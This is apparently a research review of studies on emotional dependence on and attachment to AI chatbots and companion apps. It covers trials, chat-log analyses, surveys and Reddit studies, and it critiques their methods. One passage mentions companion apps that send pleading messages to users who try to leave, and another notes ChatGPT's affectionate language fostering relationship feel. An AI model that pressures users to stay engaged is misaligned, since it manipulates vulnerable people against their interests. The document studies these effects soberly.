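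Long conversations cause the opposite problem. In the trial, the researchers classified each message separately and counted a sign as present if any message contained it. If the model wrongly flagged one message in 100, it would flag about 10% of ten-message conversations in which the sign never appeared, but about 40% of fifty-message ones. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues tested for this by calculating the chance that a fixed-size random sample of a conversation's messages would include a flagged one. With samples of ten, a conversation with one flagged message in fifty would score 0.2 instead of 1. The heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern remained. In the platform study, the model classified each conversation as a whole, which should reduce the problem.

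Nobody at OpenAI read the customers' conversations. Researchers saw only the labels assigned by automated classifiers, which protected people's privacy but prevented researchers from checking whether a flagged conversation was labeled correctly. They had tested the classifiers beforehand on a small set of internal examples, and they could compare the labels with survey answers from about 400 people. Respondents who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of affection and of seeking support, so the labels have some validity. This is still a much weaker check than reading a random sample of the flagged conversations, especially for rare signs, where false alarms can outnumber true cases. The classifiers also worked from English transcripts of spoken conversations, so they missed tone of voice.

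### A small group with very emotional conversations

Phang and colleagues compared two groups of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to it aloud. The control group was a random sample of these users. The other group, called power users, included anyone who was among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on at least one day of the study. Every sign was more common among the power users, and some, such as pet names, were more than twice as common.

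But even among power users, most seldom had emotional conversations. The researchers looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English. For most of the signs, the typical user showed the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the 600 or so in the top tenth for seeking support aren't necessarily the same people ChatGPT called by pet names.

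These figures can't show what share of all ChatGPT users are emotionally dependent, because the researchers deliberately sampled the extremes. The share is probably very small, and OpenAI's later estimates of the share of users who show signs of crisis or unhealthy attachment in a given week are also well below 1%. But ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time of the study, and one in 1,000 of them would be more than 400,000 people.

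The researchers also surveyed both groups through a pop-up in November 2024 and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that changes to its voice or personality would upset them, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The pop-up appeared on the website, but Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many people who talked to ChatGPT on their phones.

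The trial measured dependence with a full questionnaire. The platform study relied on a few survey questions, which showed only small differences, and on signs of dependence in conversations, though a person can ask a chatbot for comfort without depending on it. Saying that both studies found heavy users to be more dependent therefore slightly overstates the evidence.

Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time. Among those active on at least 14 days, the rate of emotional signs stayed flat or fell for most and rose for a few. The falls aren't very reassuring, because people entered this group on a day of exceptionally heavy use and were likely to be closer to normal later anyway.

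### Voice users and self-selection

The two studies are most useful on the question of voice, where the trial's results differed from the logs. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 real conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. On its own, that difference could reasonably suggest that hearing a human-sounding voice makes people emotional.

In the trial, people assigned to use voice didn't have clearly more emotional conversations than people assigned to type. The text version of ChatGPT used more emotional language than either voice version. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which would explain most of the gap in the logs. The trial's assigned topics may have hidden some effect of voice, but they are unlikely to have hidden a three- to tenfold difference.

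So self-selection can create a large difference among ChatGPT users that random assignment doesn't reproduce. People also choose how much to use ChatGPT, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the link between heavy use and dependence too.

### Why two studies that agree don't show causation

The difference between heavy and light users has two parts:

Observed difference = effect of heavier use + difference that would have existed anyway

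If hours of use were randomly assigned, heavy and light users would, on average, be equally dependent apart from any effect of use. But Fang and colleagues randomised the chatbot version and the conversation topic, not the number of hours, and the platform study randomised nothing. Neither study can therefore separate the effect of heavy use from differences that would exist anyway. Because the two studies agree, the correlation is less likely to be a quirk of paid participants or of one questionnaire. They are good evidence that heavy users are more dependent, but not that heavy use causes dependence.

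Heavy use and dependence might go together for at least three other reasons. People who are already attached to ChatGPT will want to use it more. A bad month could also increase both. For example, someone whose partner leaves in the second week may see fewer people, talk to ChatGPT every night and feel unable to do without it. Finally, the overlap is partly a matter of definition, because the questions on problematic use cover preoccupation and loss of control, which light users will rarely report.

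The trial's starting measurements rule out one simple form of self-selection, in which heavy users are just people who had little social contact to begin with. People who began with less contact did use ChatGPT slightly more, but the correlation was only −0.09, and they tended to gain contact over the month. After adjusting for starting levels, the correlation between use and change in socialising is about −0.22. But this adjustment can't account for events during the month, such as a breakup in the second week. Folk and Dunn's 12-month surveys have a similar problem with events between surveys.

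The lack of differences between versions also does not show that heavy use is harmless. Suppose the engaging voice had increased usage time by half a standard deviation, and the whole correlation of −0.22 between usage time and socialising was causal. Socialising would then have fallen by about 0.11 standard deviations more with the engaging voice than with text. With roughly 330 people using each version, the trial would have missed a difference that small about seven times in ten. This is a realistic possibility, because the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic.

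### Making the chatbot warmer

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a larger trial, in which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues randomised the chatbot's warmth. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers altered the internal calculations of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendly ones joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user. Participants couldn't undo the change by asking the model to behave differently, which sometimes works when a chatbot's manner comes from written instructions.

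The table shows how the warm versions compared with the cold ones.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Relying on the AI and its advice | +2.7 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, well-being) | 0.00 standard deviations |
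| Social health (loneliness, social contact) | +0.04 standard deviations |

Chance is unlikely to explain the first five differences but could easily explain the last two. The trial was large enough that an effect of more than about 0.1 standard deviations on either kind of health is unlikely. A company can therefore make people more attached to a chatbot by making it warmer, and four weeks of this attachment neither improved nor clearly damaged their health.

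Attachment was strongest for the moderately warm version, not the warmest. The researchers also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily warmer. In warmth, the typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to the version that produced the most attachment. If companies kept making their models warmer, users would probably become more attached before they became irritated.

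Participants also seemed to want the warm chatbot more while enjoying it less. They rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Their sadness at the end of conversations grew, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. The researchers counted 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more but liking it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependence. About a quarter would have fallen into this category even if everyone's ratings had drifted at random, so the comparison between versions is more informative. One additional person fell into the category for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional topics.

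Warmth increased attachment in the British trial, but the engaging voice had no detectable effect in the OpenAI and MIT trial. This may be because the British trial had twice as many people and a stronger contrast between versions. It also measured everyday feelings, such as being sad when a chat ends, which change more easily than the intense longing covered by the other trial's questionnaire. The two results are compatible if warmth produces mild attachment in many people but severe dependence in few or none within a month.

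### Changing the amount of use

Kirk and colleagues' trial can't show what heavy use does. Everyone in it had about the same number of conversations, and the researchers didn't randomise the comparison with 1,506 people who had only one conversation.

Other trials have randomised use itself, but their main results concern loneliness, not dependence. In the University of British Columbia trial, chatting with an AI friend did no more for students' loneliness than keeping a journal, and in the French trial, adults asked to confide in an AI every day became lonelier. These results make it more plausible that frequent emotional use can do harm. But both trials compared an alternative with roughly one conversation a day, which is far less use than talking to ChatGPT for three hours every night.

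It would be unethical to make people use a chatbot for three hours a night, but researchers could randomly offer some heavy users a daily limit and leave others alone. The effect of use could then be estimated as:

Effect per hour = difference in dependence between the groups ÷ difference in daily hours

If the limit reduced use by half an hour a day and dependence by 0.1 points, the estimate would be 0.2 points per hour of daily use. This assumes that the limit affects dependence only by reducing use, which might be false if being offered the limit made people reflect on their habits. The estimate would still be far more informative than another correlation. OpenAI or the maker of any large companion app could run this experiment with users who agreed to take part.

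### OpenAI's role, and ChatGPT as a stand-in for companions

Both 2025 papers list the same 11 researchers, four of them from OpenAI. The OpenAI researchers built the classifiers and analysed the platform data, while their MIT colleagues advised on the survey questions. Both teams designed and ran the trial and analysed the results. The two studies are therefore less independent of each other than a company's study and a university's study would normally be.

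As safeguards, the teams registered the trial's main questions in advance, an outside ethics board approved it, and OpenAI published the classifiers' wording so that others could use them. The results also aren't especially flattering to OpenAI, since its heaviest users did worst. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis of the logs, and because the trial had no group without AI, it could compare versions of ChatGPT but could not have shown that ChatGPT was harmful overall. Self-selection would also be a convenient explanation for OpenAI of the link with heavy use, although the evidence on voice suggests that it could explain a good part of it.

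Studying AI companionship through ChatGPT is reasonable because so many people use it for company. Kirk and colleagues surveyed their British participants and found that a third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of these people had used general assistants, and only 5% had used a product made for companionship.

But ChatGPT is a poor proxy for a romance app. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial didn't choose their chatbot's voice, and many didn't choose what to talk about. Replika users can choose a partner's name and appearance and keep the relationship going for years, and some companion apps send pleading messages to people who try to leave. Dependence is probably more common and more severe on such apps. The link between dependence and hours of use may also be different, because someone who spends all day on a companion app wants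 companionship, while most people who use ChatGPT all day are working.

### Whether the findings transfer

Some people who use deployed chatbots rely on them emotionally. The evidence from logs is indirect, but the survey answers and the small group of users with very emotional conversations are hard to explain otherwise. Such reliance seems to be rare on ChatGPT, and no comparable logs show how common it is on companion apps.

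Heavier users show more signs of dependence both in the trial and on the platform, but it is still unknown whether heavy use causes any of that dependence. Warmth does have a causal effect on attachment, and the effect probably extends to real users, because the British trial recruited a broad sample of adults and its most effective version was only somewhat warmer than products already on sale. People who choose a warm companion may become even more attached to it than people who were randomly assigned one.

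The effect sizes aren't comparable, because the trials used rating scales and the platform study mostly counted signs of dependence in conversations. The trials probably understate how severe dependence can become. Their participants used a chatbot for a month, mostly for a few minutes a day, whereas OpenAI's power users were among the world's 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. A trial of 981 people would probably include nobody who used a chatbot that heavily.

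## What users report and what their chat logs show

Outside researchers can rarely see a companion app's logs, so they ask users what they do or persuade them to share their conversations. The two methods produce very different estimates of how common companionship is. In one study of Character.AI, the share of people using it for companionship was 12%, 51% or 93%, depending on the measure.

### Three measures of companionship on Character.AI

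In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. They recruited all participants through Prolific and paid them $4 each for a ten-minute survey. They paid 237 of them another $20 each to donate their chat histories, which came to 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

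The lowest figure, 11.8%, is the share of people who said their main reason for using the chatbots was social or relational, which Zhang and colleagues call companionship. They could choose only one answer, so someone who spends two hours a day on adventure stories and twenty minutes talking about a divorce could truthfully choose "entertainment".

The survey also asked people to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords. GPT-4o sorted the answers into categories, which could overlap, and found companionship terms in 51.0% of the answers. The wording of the question probably raised this figure. The question offered "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, according to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026). Two of those words suggest companionship, and some people may have picked from the list.

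The highest figure, 92.9%, is the share of donors who had at least one companionship conversation. Meta's Llama 3 summarised each session in a sentence or two, and GPT-4o then assigned each summary to one category. Human checkers agreed with 97% of the summaries they read and 93% of the classifications.

Donors needed only one companionship conversation to count towards the 92.9%, and the average donor gave about 20 sessions. If each session had a one-in-eight chance of involving companionship, 93% of people with 20 sessions would have at least one such session (1 − (7/8)²⁰). Labelling errors also add up across sessions, as they did across messages in the OpenAI and MIT trial. The true share of sessions involving companionship is probably well above one in eight, since Zhang and colleagues found emotional or social support in 80.3% of sessions, but it can't be inferred from the 92.9% figure.

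Zhang and colleagues also report that 47.8% of the donors who had not named companionship as their main purpose had at least one companionship conversation. This figure and the 92.9% figure for all donors can't both be right, because most donors had not named companionship as their main purpose. The 47.8% may be a share of conversations rather than donors.

The three main figures can all be correct, since they measure people's main reason for using the app, how they describe the relationship, and whether they have ever used the app for companionship. None measures how much of their time on the app people spend on companionship.

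### When the romance is between a prince and a goblin

Many people use Character.AI to write stories with a chatbot, which makes its logs hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of sessions, but they acknowledge that a conversation can look like companionship because the story calls for it. In one session, the user and the chatbot played a prince and a goblin girl who had swapped bodies and were discussing their feelings. The user may have been lonely or may just have enjoyed the plot.

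The same problem affects conversations that sound more serious. One of the published examples of "emotional and social support" describes a user asking a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during an ongoing conflict. The conflict could be a real family feud, but the description reads more like fantasy fiction. A two-sentence summary can easily omit the details that would show which it is.

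*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 transcripts that users had donated, then excluded very short ones and any role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. This left 98 of the 496 Character.AI transcripts (20%) and 47 of the 57 from Replika (82%). The comparison is rough because some transcripts were excluded for length and the Replika sample is tiny. Still, a finding about "companion apps" that comes mostly from Character.AI may partly be a finding about interactive fiction.

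Role-play can still matter to the person doing it. One of Zhang and colleagues' respondents wrote of a "borderline delusional" attachment to a character. A transcript might look the same whether or not the user kept thinking about the story afterwards, so researchers need to ask users.

### Who hands over their chats

Only 21% of the people in Zhang and colleagues' survey donated chats. Donors were more likely to be single, to have used Character.AI for a long time and to feel comfortable confiding in chatbots. They also tended to have lower well-being. A table in the supplement links more intense use of the app to lower odds of donating, but the text beside it describes donors as more intense users.

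Donors also chose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages. They had to install a browser extension and upload a file, which would have put off people who are less comfortable with computers or use Character.AI only on a phone.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates who is likely to donate and adjusts the results accordingly. The method works best with a variable that affects donation but has no direct effect on well-being, such as a randomly varied payment. The researchers had no such variable. They predicted donation from characteristics such as age and relationship status, which also appear in their analysis of well-being, so the correction depends heavily on statistical assumptions. It also can't account for conversations that donors held back.

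For the senior thesis *Emotional Risks and Ethical Challenges in AI Companionship* (2026), a Princeton student built a browser extension and a website where people could review, redact and donate their ChatGPT conversations, but nobody donated any. The student then turned to WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and used a language-based detector to pick out 25,000 that seemed to involve companionship. Most were emotionally supportive talk, chat about daily life or fiction, and explicit romance or sex was less prominent. ChatGPT itself often used the affectionate language and asked the questions that made a conversation feel like a relationship.

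Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by running their own app, though usually with few people. *RealCompanion* (2026) contains 27,218 messages from only ten users' chats with an AI companion app. Most of the messages are greetings, accounts of the day and running jokes. The companion wrote first on 217 of the 430 active days, and the user on 207. On an app like this, the number of days a person uses the companion partly depends on how often the software starts a conversation, so frequent use is weaker evidence of devotion than companies may suggest.

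### Companionship use and well-being

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being by asking people to rate six statements, on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging, from 1 to 7. More intense use of Character.AI was associated with higher well-being. But people who used it mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower than other people who used it equally intensely. Zhang and colleagues call their coefficients standardised, but the baseline of 4.57 in the same analysis suggests that well-being stayed on its original scale. If so, the gap is about half a point on the seven-point scale. The gap between single people and everyone else was almost the same size.

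Only one of the seven questions used to measure "intensity" asks how long people spend on the app each day. Others ask whether they are proud to tell people about it and whether they would be sorry to lose it, so someone enthusiastic about the app could score highly without using it much. This may be why the result seems to contradict the OpenAI and MIT trial, in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up socialising less. Among the people who donated chats, Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between intensity and well-being.

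The next table shows how the results differ between measures of companionship. The last two columns show how much the association between companionship and well-being changes as people use the app more intensely or feel more willing to confide in it.

| Measure of companionship | Association with well-being | Change with more intense use | Change with more disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated main purpose | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
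| Keywords describing the relationship | −0.32 | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of donated sessions | −0.27 | −0.13 (not significant) | No estimate |

All three measures, including the one that comes from chats, link companionship to lower well-being, so the link is unlikely to come only from how gloomy people fill in surveys. The sizes of the three links aren't directly comparable, because the last measure is a proportion and the others are yes-or-no labels.

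The results for intensity and disclosure are weaker. They reach statistical significance only when companionship use is measured by people's stated main purpose, and only about 133 people named companionship. Among people with other main purposes, well-being rose by 0.30 for each unit of intensity. Among companionship users, it barely changed (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01), so those who used the app most intensely were no worse off than those who used it lightly. The gap between the two groups widened with intensity because well-being was higher among intense users with other purposes.

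The result for disclosure is more worrying. The same calculation gives 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30, so companionship users who felt more comfortable confiding in the chatbot reported lower well-being. The questions did not measure how much they had told it.

### Why one survey can't show cause

Zhang and colleagues asked about chatbot use and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. As with heavy use of ChatGPT, either one could affect the other, or something else could affect both. Unhappiness could also lead people to disclose more, since someone who is miserable has more to confide.

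Some evidence suggests that people's circumstances account for part of the link. Those with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the size of people's social networks instead of how intensely they used the app, the companionship gap shrank from −0.48 to −0.22. Neither number is the effect of companionship, and adjusting for circumstances that the survey didn't cover could shrink the gap further.

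When asked about benefits, some respondents credited chatbots with easing their loneliness or helping them practise talking to people. One answered a question about harms by writing, "I do not talk to my husband anymore". These accounts deserve attention, particularly as leads for future studies, but people are often poor judges of what their lives would have been like without a chatbot, and the trouble in that marriage could have started before the respondent used one.

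The same team's surveys, taken a year apart, help show which events came first. To rule out unmeasured causes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use chatbots for companionship or for something else, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

### Chats and stories that people post online

Posts on Reddit are much easier to collect than private chats. For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations from 2022 and 2023 that users had posted in forums about Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. They used one model to extract the text, with about 90% accuracy, and another to score each message from 0 to 1 on eight emotions.

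In the chat logs, companions mirrored their users' emotions. The users' and companions' emotions matched more closely in real conversations than in randomly paired ones, and when a user's message was strongly emotional, the reply tended to express more of that emotion than usual. But the mirroring was partial, and it was stronger for joy than for anger. A one-point rise in the user's joy went with a rise of 0.33 in the reply, compared with 0.11 for anger. The companions' replies also expressed more joy and less anger than the users' messages, so companions seem to mirror good moods more readily than bad ones.

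Chu and colleagues liken this mirroring to how people form emotional bonds, but they compared it statistically with random pairings, not with conversations between people. They also report that the average similarity between a user's message and the reply, 0.46, is significantly above zero. This means little, because scores that are never negative can't produce a similarity below zero. The finding that mirroring occurs in deployed companions is sound, but excerpts of five or six turns are too short to show whether it makes users attached.

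They also acknowledge that their sample is self-selected and often sensational. About 27% of the conversations contained extreme sexual, violent, harassing or self-harm content. That figure mainly reflects what people think is worth posting, and other forum members often replied with jokes. Selection should distort the mirroring result less, because mirroring is a relationship between one message and the next. It could still have some effect if people post screenshots of replies that seem unusually human.

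In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from another Reddit forum, which shares the paper's name and has more than 27,000 members. People there mostly post about being in love. The researchers found clear net benefits in 25.4% of posts and net harm in 3.0%. However, Reddit's system gave them only the highest-ranked posts, and the forum describes itself as a supportive community. Posts celebrating a relationship with a chatbot will probably earn more votes there than posts regretting one, and people who have quit may not post at all.

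Pataranutaporn and colleagues also conclude that these relationships rarely begin on purpose. In 10.2% of the posts, someone had fallen for an AI while using it for something else, and in 6.5%, someone had deliberately looked for a companion. More than 80% of the posts described neither. Among those that did describe one or the other, about 61% reported an accidental start, so deliberate searching was less common but not rare. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the posts, and its labels had only moderate agreement with a second model's.

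ChatGPT was the forum's most popular partner, appearing in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Replika and Character.AI users have their own forums, so these figures don't measure market share.

### Companionship in ChatGPT and Claude

Companies can avoid most of these problems by sampling their own logs, and their figures for companionship are far lower. OpenAI's researchers found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were about games or role-play, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. They called the 1.9% "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, but it amounts to more than 47 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day.

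Anthropic's figures are similar. For *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), the company searched a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations for "affective" ones, which it defines as personal exchanges that people enter because of emotional or psychological needs. Its newer study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), covers a broader category.

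| Product | What the company counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT | Messages involving games or role-play | 0.4% |
| Claude, 2025 | Conversations for companionship or role-play | Under 0.5% |
| Claude, 2025 | All affective conversations | 2.9% |
| Claude, 2026 | Conversations seeking personal guidance | About 6% |

The rise from 2.9% to 6% doesn't mean that emotional use of Claude doubled, because the 6% figure is for personal guidance, which includes questions about health, careers and money. Only 12% of those conversations concerned relationships, or about 0.7% of the sample. Anthropic also kept only one conversation per user this time, so someone who talked to Claude every night counted the same as someone who tried it once.

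OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026, but its published topics don't separate companionship from other kinds of "self-expression". In the report that launched the project, OpenAI (2026) says that it excludes users who give their age as under 18 and those who have opted out of having their data used for training. Teenagers and people with something private to discuss are particularly important to include in a study of companionship.

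Sorting conversations into categories can also hide companionship that occurs in conversations labelled as something else. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that Anthropic noticed long coaching or counselling sessions occasionally turning into companionship. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorted participants' ChatGPT conversations by whether the chatbot acted as an assistant, an adviser or a companion, and found that mental health was a prominent topic in the companion group. A classifier that allows only one label per conversation might file a companion conversation about mental health under health.

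Small shares of conversations are compatible with large shares of people. If everyone has the same number of conversations, then:

Share of conversations = share of users who ever seek companionship × share of their conversations that involve it

Companionship can be rare in chat logs even if many users seek it. For example, if a third of an assistant's users, the share in Kirk and colleagues' British survey, sought companionship in 1.5% of their conversations, it would account for only 0.5% of all conversations. The 1.5% is invented for illustration.

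Results also depend on which logs are analysed. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role-play was the second most common use, but all games and role-play made up just 0.4% of OpenAI's own sample. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two samples covered different people, though the categories also differ.

### What a questionnaire can miss

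Many laboratory studies of companions measure everything with questionnaires, and these results suggest two ways that this could mislead researchers. The first is in recruitment. If researchers had recruited only people who gave companionship as their main purpose, they would have found about 133 in Zhang and colleagues' sample and excluded about 467 others who described their chatbots in companionship terms. Those 467 may well be less attached, so an experiment on the 133 could overstate the effect on typical users.

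The second problem is in the results. When people report their chatbot use, their willingness to confide and their mood in the same few minutes, how they see themselves can influence all three answers and make them correlate. Zhang and colleagues' findings on intensity and disclosure could be examples, since neither appeared clearly with the other measures of companionship. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem when researchers use participants' own ratings to explain an effect, as De Freitas and colleagues did with feeling heard.

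Adding chat logs would help, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, which combined surveys with automated labels for emotional use. But logs alone would introduce a different error, because a model can't reliably tell a confession from a line spoken in character. Researchers could easily improve on this by showing participants a few of their own conversations and asking whether they were speaking as themselves or playing a part. They could then check both the survey answers and the model's labels against these responses. Participants should find it easier to judge particular conversations than their "main purpose" over several months.

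## Attachment over time and grief when a companion changes

In an experiment published in 2021, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University found that people tired of an AI companion over time. Yet when companies have changed or closed companion apps, some users have grieved as they would for a person. Both findings can be true, because people who tire of a companion usually stop using it and so don't grieve when it changes.

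### Seven chats with Mitsuku

Croes and Antheunis had 118 people hold seven conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku (now called Kuki), a chatbot that plays an 18-year-old woman from Leeds and has won the Loebner Prize for humanlike chatbots five times. Each conversation lasted at least five minutes, and participants rated the relationship lower as the study went on. In *Interview on chatbots*, van Zundert (2019) reports that people found Mitsuku funny and impressive at first but were generally disappointed after a few chats.

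Most of the participants were students. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022), a later analysis of the same conversations, describes 60 participants chosen at random. Of these, 45 were women and 83% were Dutch, and the average age was 24. None had talked to Mitsuku before.

The sample was narrow, but the chatbot was probably the bigger problem. Mitsuku repeated itself, barely remembered earlier chats, sometimes gave incomprehensible replies and kept reminding people that it was a robot. It also talked about itself less, with such statements falling from 28% of its utterances in the first conversation to 20% in the last. Participants may have come to like Mitsuku less without treating it differently, since there was no clear change in how often they confided something, asked a question or made a joke.

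The researchers also reminded people to chat, so participants who had lost interest carried on and gave low ratings. They would probably have left a real app. In *Connect With Me*, a two-week study of regular chatbot use, average daily chat time fell from 18.5 minutes on the first day to 8.5 on the last, and most of the drop came by the third day.

### Enjoyment still fades with newer chatbots

Croes and Antheunis told van Zundert that they would love to repeat the experiment in a few years. Since then, companions have moved to language models, which write new replies instead of following a script, and many companions can now draw on months of earlier conversations.

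The closest thing to a repeat is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues' British trial of warm and cold chatbots. Over time, people given the warm versions enjoyed them less but grew sadder when conversations ended, while people given the cold versions slowly came to enjoy them more. With every version, people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by an average of 1.7 points out of 100 each week. Researchers who asked only how much people liked the chatbot, or how well it understood them, would have concluded that the bond was fading.

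Kirk and colleagues also tested one popular explanation for Mitsuku's failure, its poor memory. They randomly gave some participants a chatbot that could use their earlier conversations. Participants rated its memory 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without access. But they didn't find it clearly more engaging or likeable, and they rated it only 3 points more like a friend. Mitsuku's nonsensical replies may have contributed more to its failure than its poor memory did.

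At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot. They rated their sadness at parting 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 for those who left without a goodbye.

Smaller studies of individual users also show bonds forming. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* interviewed 25 people about Replika over 12 weeks and found that relationships grew gradually, though people differed a lot in when they began to confide. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024) followed 11 people using a GPT-4 chatbot and also found very different outcomes. It argues that group averages poorly describe how friendships develop, and notes that laboratory studies of groups and studies of individuals in everyday life have contradicted each other.

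An experiment and a survey of users can even give opposite results. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people try a companion. Over a month, 900 of them come to feel 10 points less close to it and 100 feel 30 points closer. The average change is (900 × −10 + 100 × 30) / 1,000 = −6 points, so an experiment that keeps everyone talking to the companion would show a fall in average closeness. If the 900 delete the app, a survey of its remaining users would include only people who grew closer.

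### Reproducing a companion relationship in a study

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers can reproduce these relationships with their own chatbot. If so, researchers can study attachment without access to a company's product.

The researchers first surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI. Participants rated their companions on 22 measures, mostly on seven-point scales, covering how humanlike the companion seemed, how much they confided in it and how dependent on it they felt. The researchers then built Study Bot on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a plain chat window and a memory of previous sessions. They invited 139 of the surveyed users who had shared chat histories covering more than a month. In the first week, 110 of them talked to Study Bot and rated it on the same measures. The researchers asked them to return once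 a week, and 84 completed the fourth session.

Hwang and colleagues call Study Bot generic, and it had no avatar or invented personality. But its instructions began by describing the model as an AI companion, so it was closer to a commercial companion than an ordinary assistant is.

In both studies, people who saw more capacity for thought and planning in a chatbot felt more as if they were with a friend, engaged with it more and were more attached to it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the survey, Hwang and colleagues tested 840 chains of associations like this one, and all were statistically significant except those involving one measure, the sentiment of what people disclosed. A likely reason is that enthusiastic users give high ratings across the board. That could also explain why the two studies agree, since the same users then rated Study Bot.

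The studies agree less on how strong the bond was. The table shows how much higher people rated their own companion than Study Bot.

| Rating | Gap in week 1 | Gap in week 2 | Gap in week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of the relationship, such as being irreplaceable | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| Expected distress if cut off from it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Feeling comfortable, as if with a friend | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
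| Depth of what people confide | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that people's feelings about Study Bot began to converge with their feelings about their own companions from the third week. The gaps shrank after week 2, but for most of these ratings they only returned to about their size after one conversation. The main exception is the depth of what people confided. The pattern looks more like a good first impression, a disappointing second week and a recovery than a growing bond.

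By week 4, the gaps for attachment and engagement were no longer statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two bonds were equal. The study had so few people that the true gap in attachment could plausibly be anything from zero to half a point. The researchers also fitted U-shaped curves to the ratings and predicted that most of the gaps would close after two to four more sessions. But a U-shaped curve keeps rising, so extending it a little further would predict that people prefer Study Bot to the companion they chose.

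Study Bot was therefore a reasonable stand-in for studying which attitudes go together, at least among people who already had a companion. But it worked poorly for studying loss, because participants found it much easier to replace than their own companions and expected to miss it less. The study also can't show how newcomers would respond, since every participant already used a companion app and their feelings about that companion strongly predicted their feelings about Study Bot.

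### When companies change or close a companion

An experiment that made people attached to a chatbot and then deleted it would be cruel, but companies sometimes do something similar for business or legal reasons. These natural experiments are valuable because the company chooses the date, so a user's mood or circumstances can't explain why the companion changed.

In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, including for paying adults outside Italy, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that many users found warm, with the cooler GPT-5. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues studied both changes. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products and compared the 30 days before each change with the 30 days after.

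The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, with users describing their chatbot as "gone" or "someone else". Of these posts, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

Boles links Replika's larger rise to the app's focus on intimate relationships. That is plausible, but the two changes differed in other ways. Replika's maker removed a sexual feature without warning, while OpenAI advertised its new model in advance.

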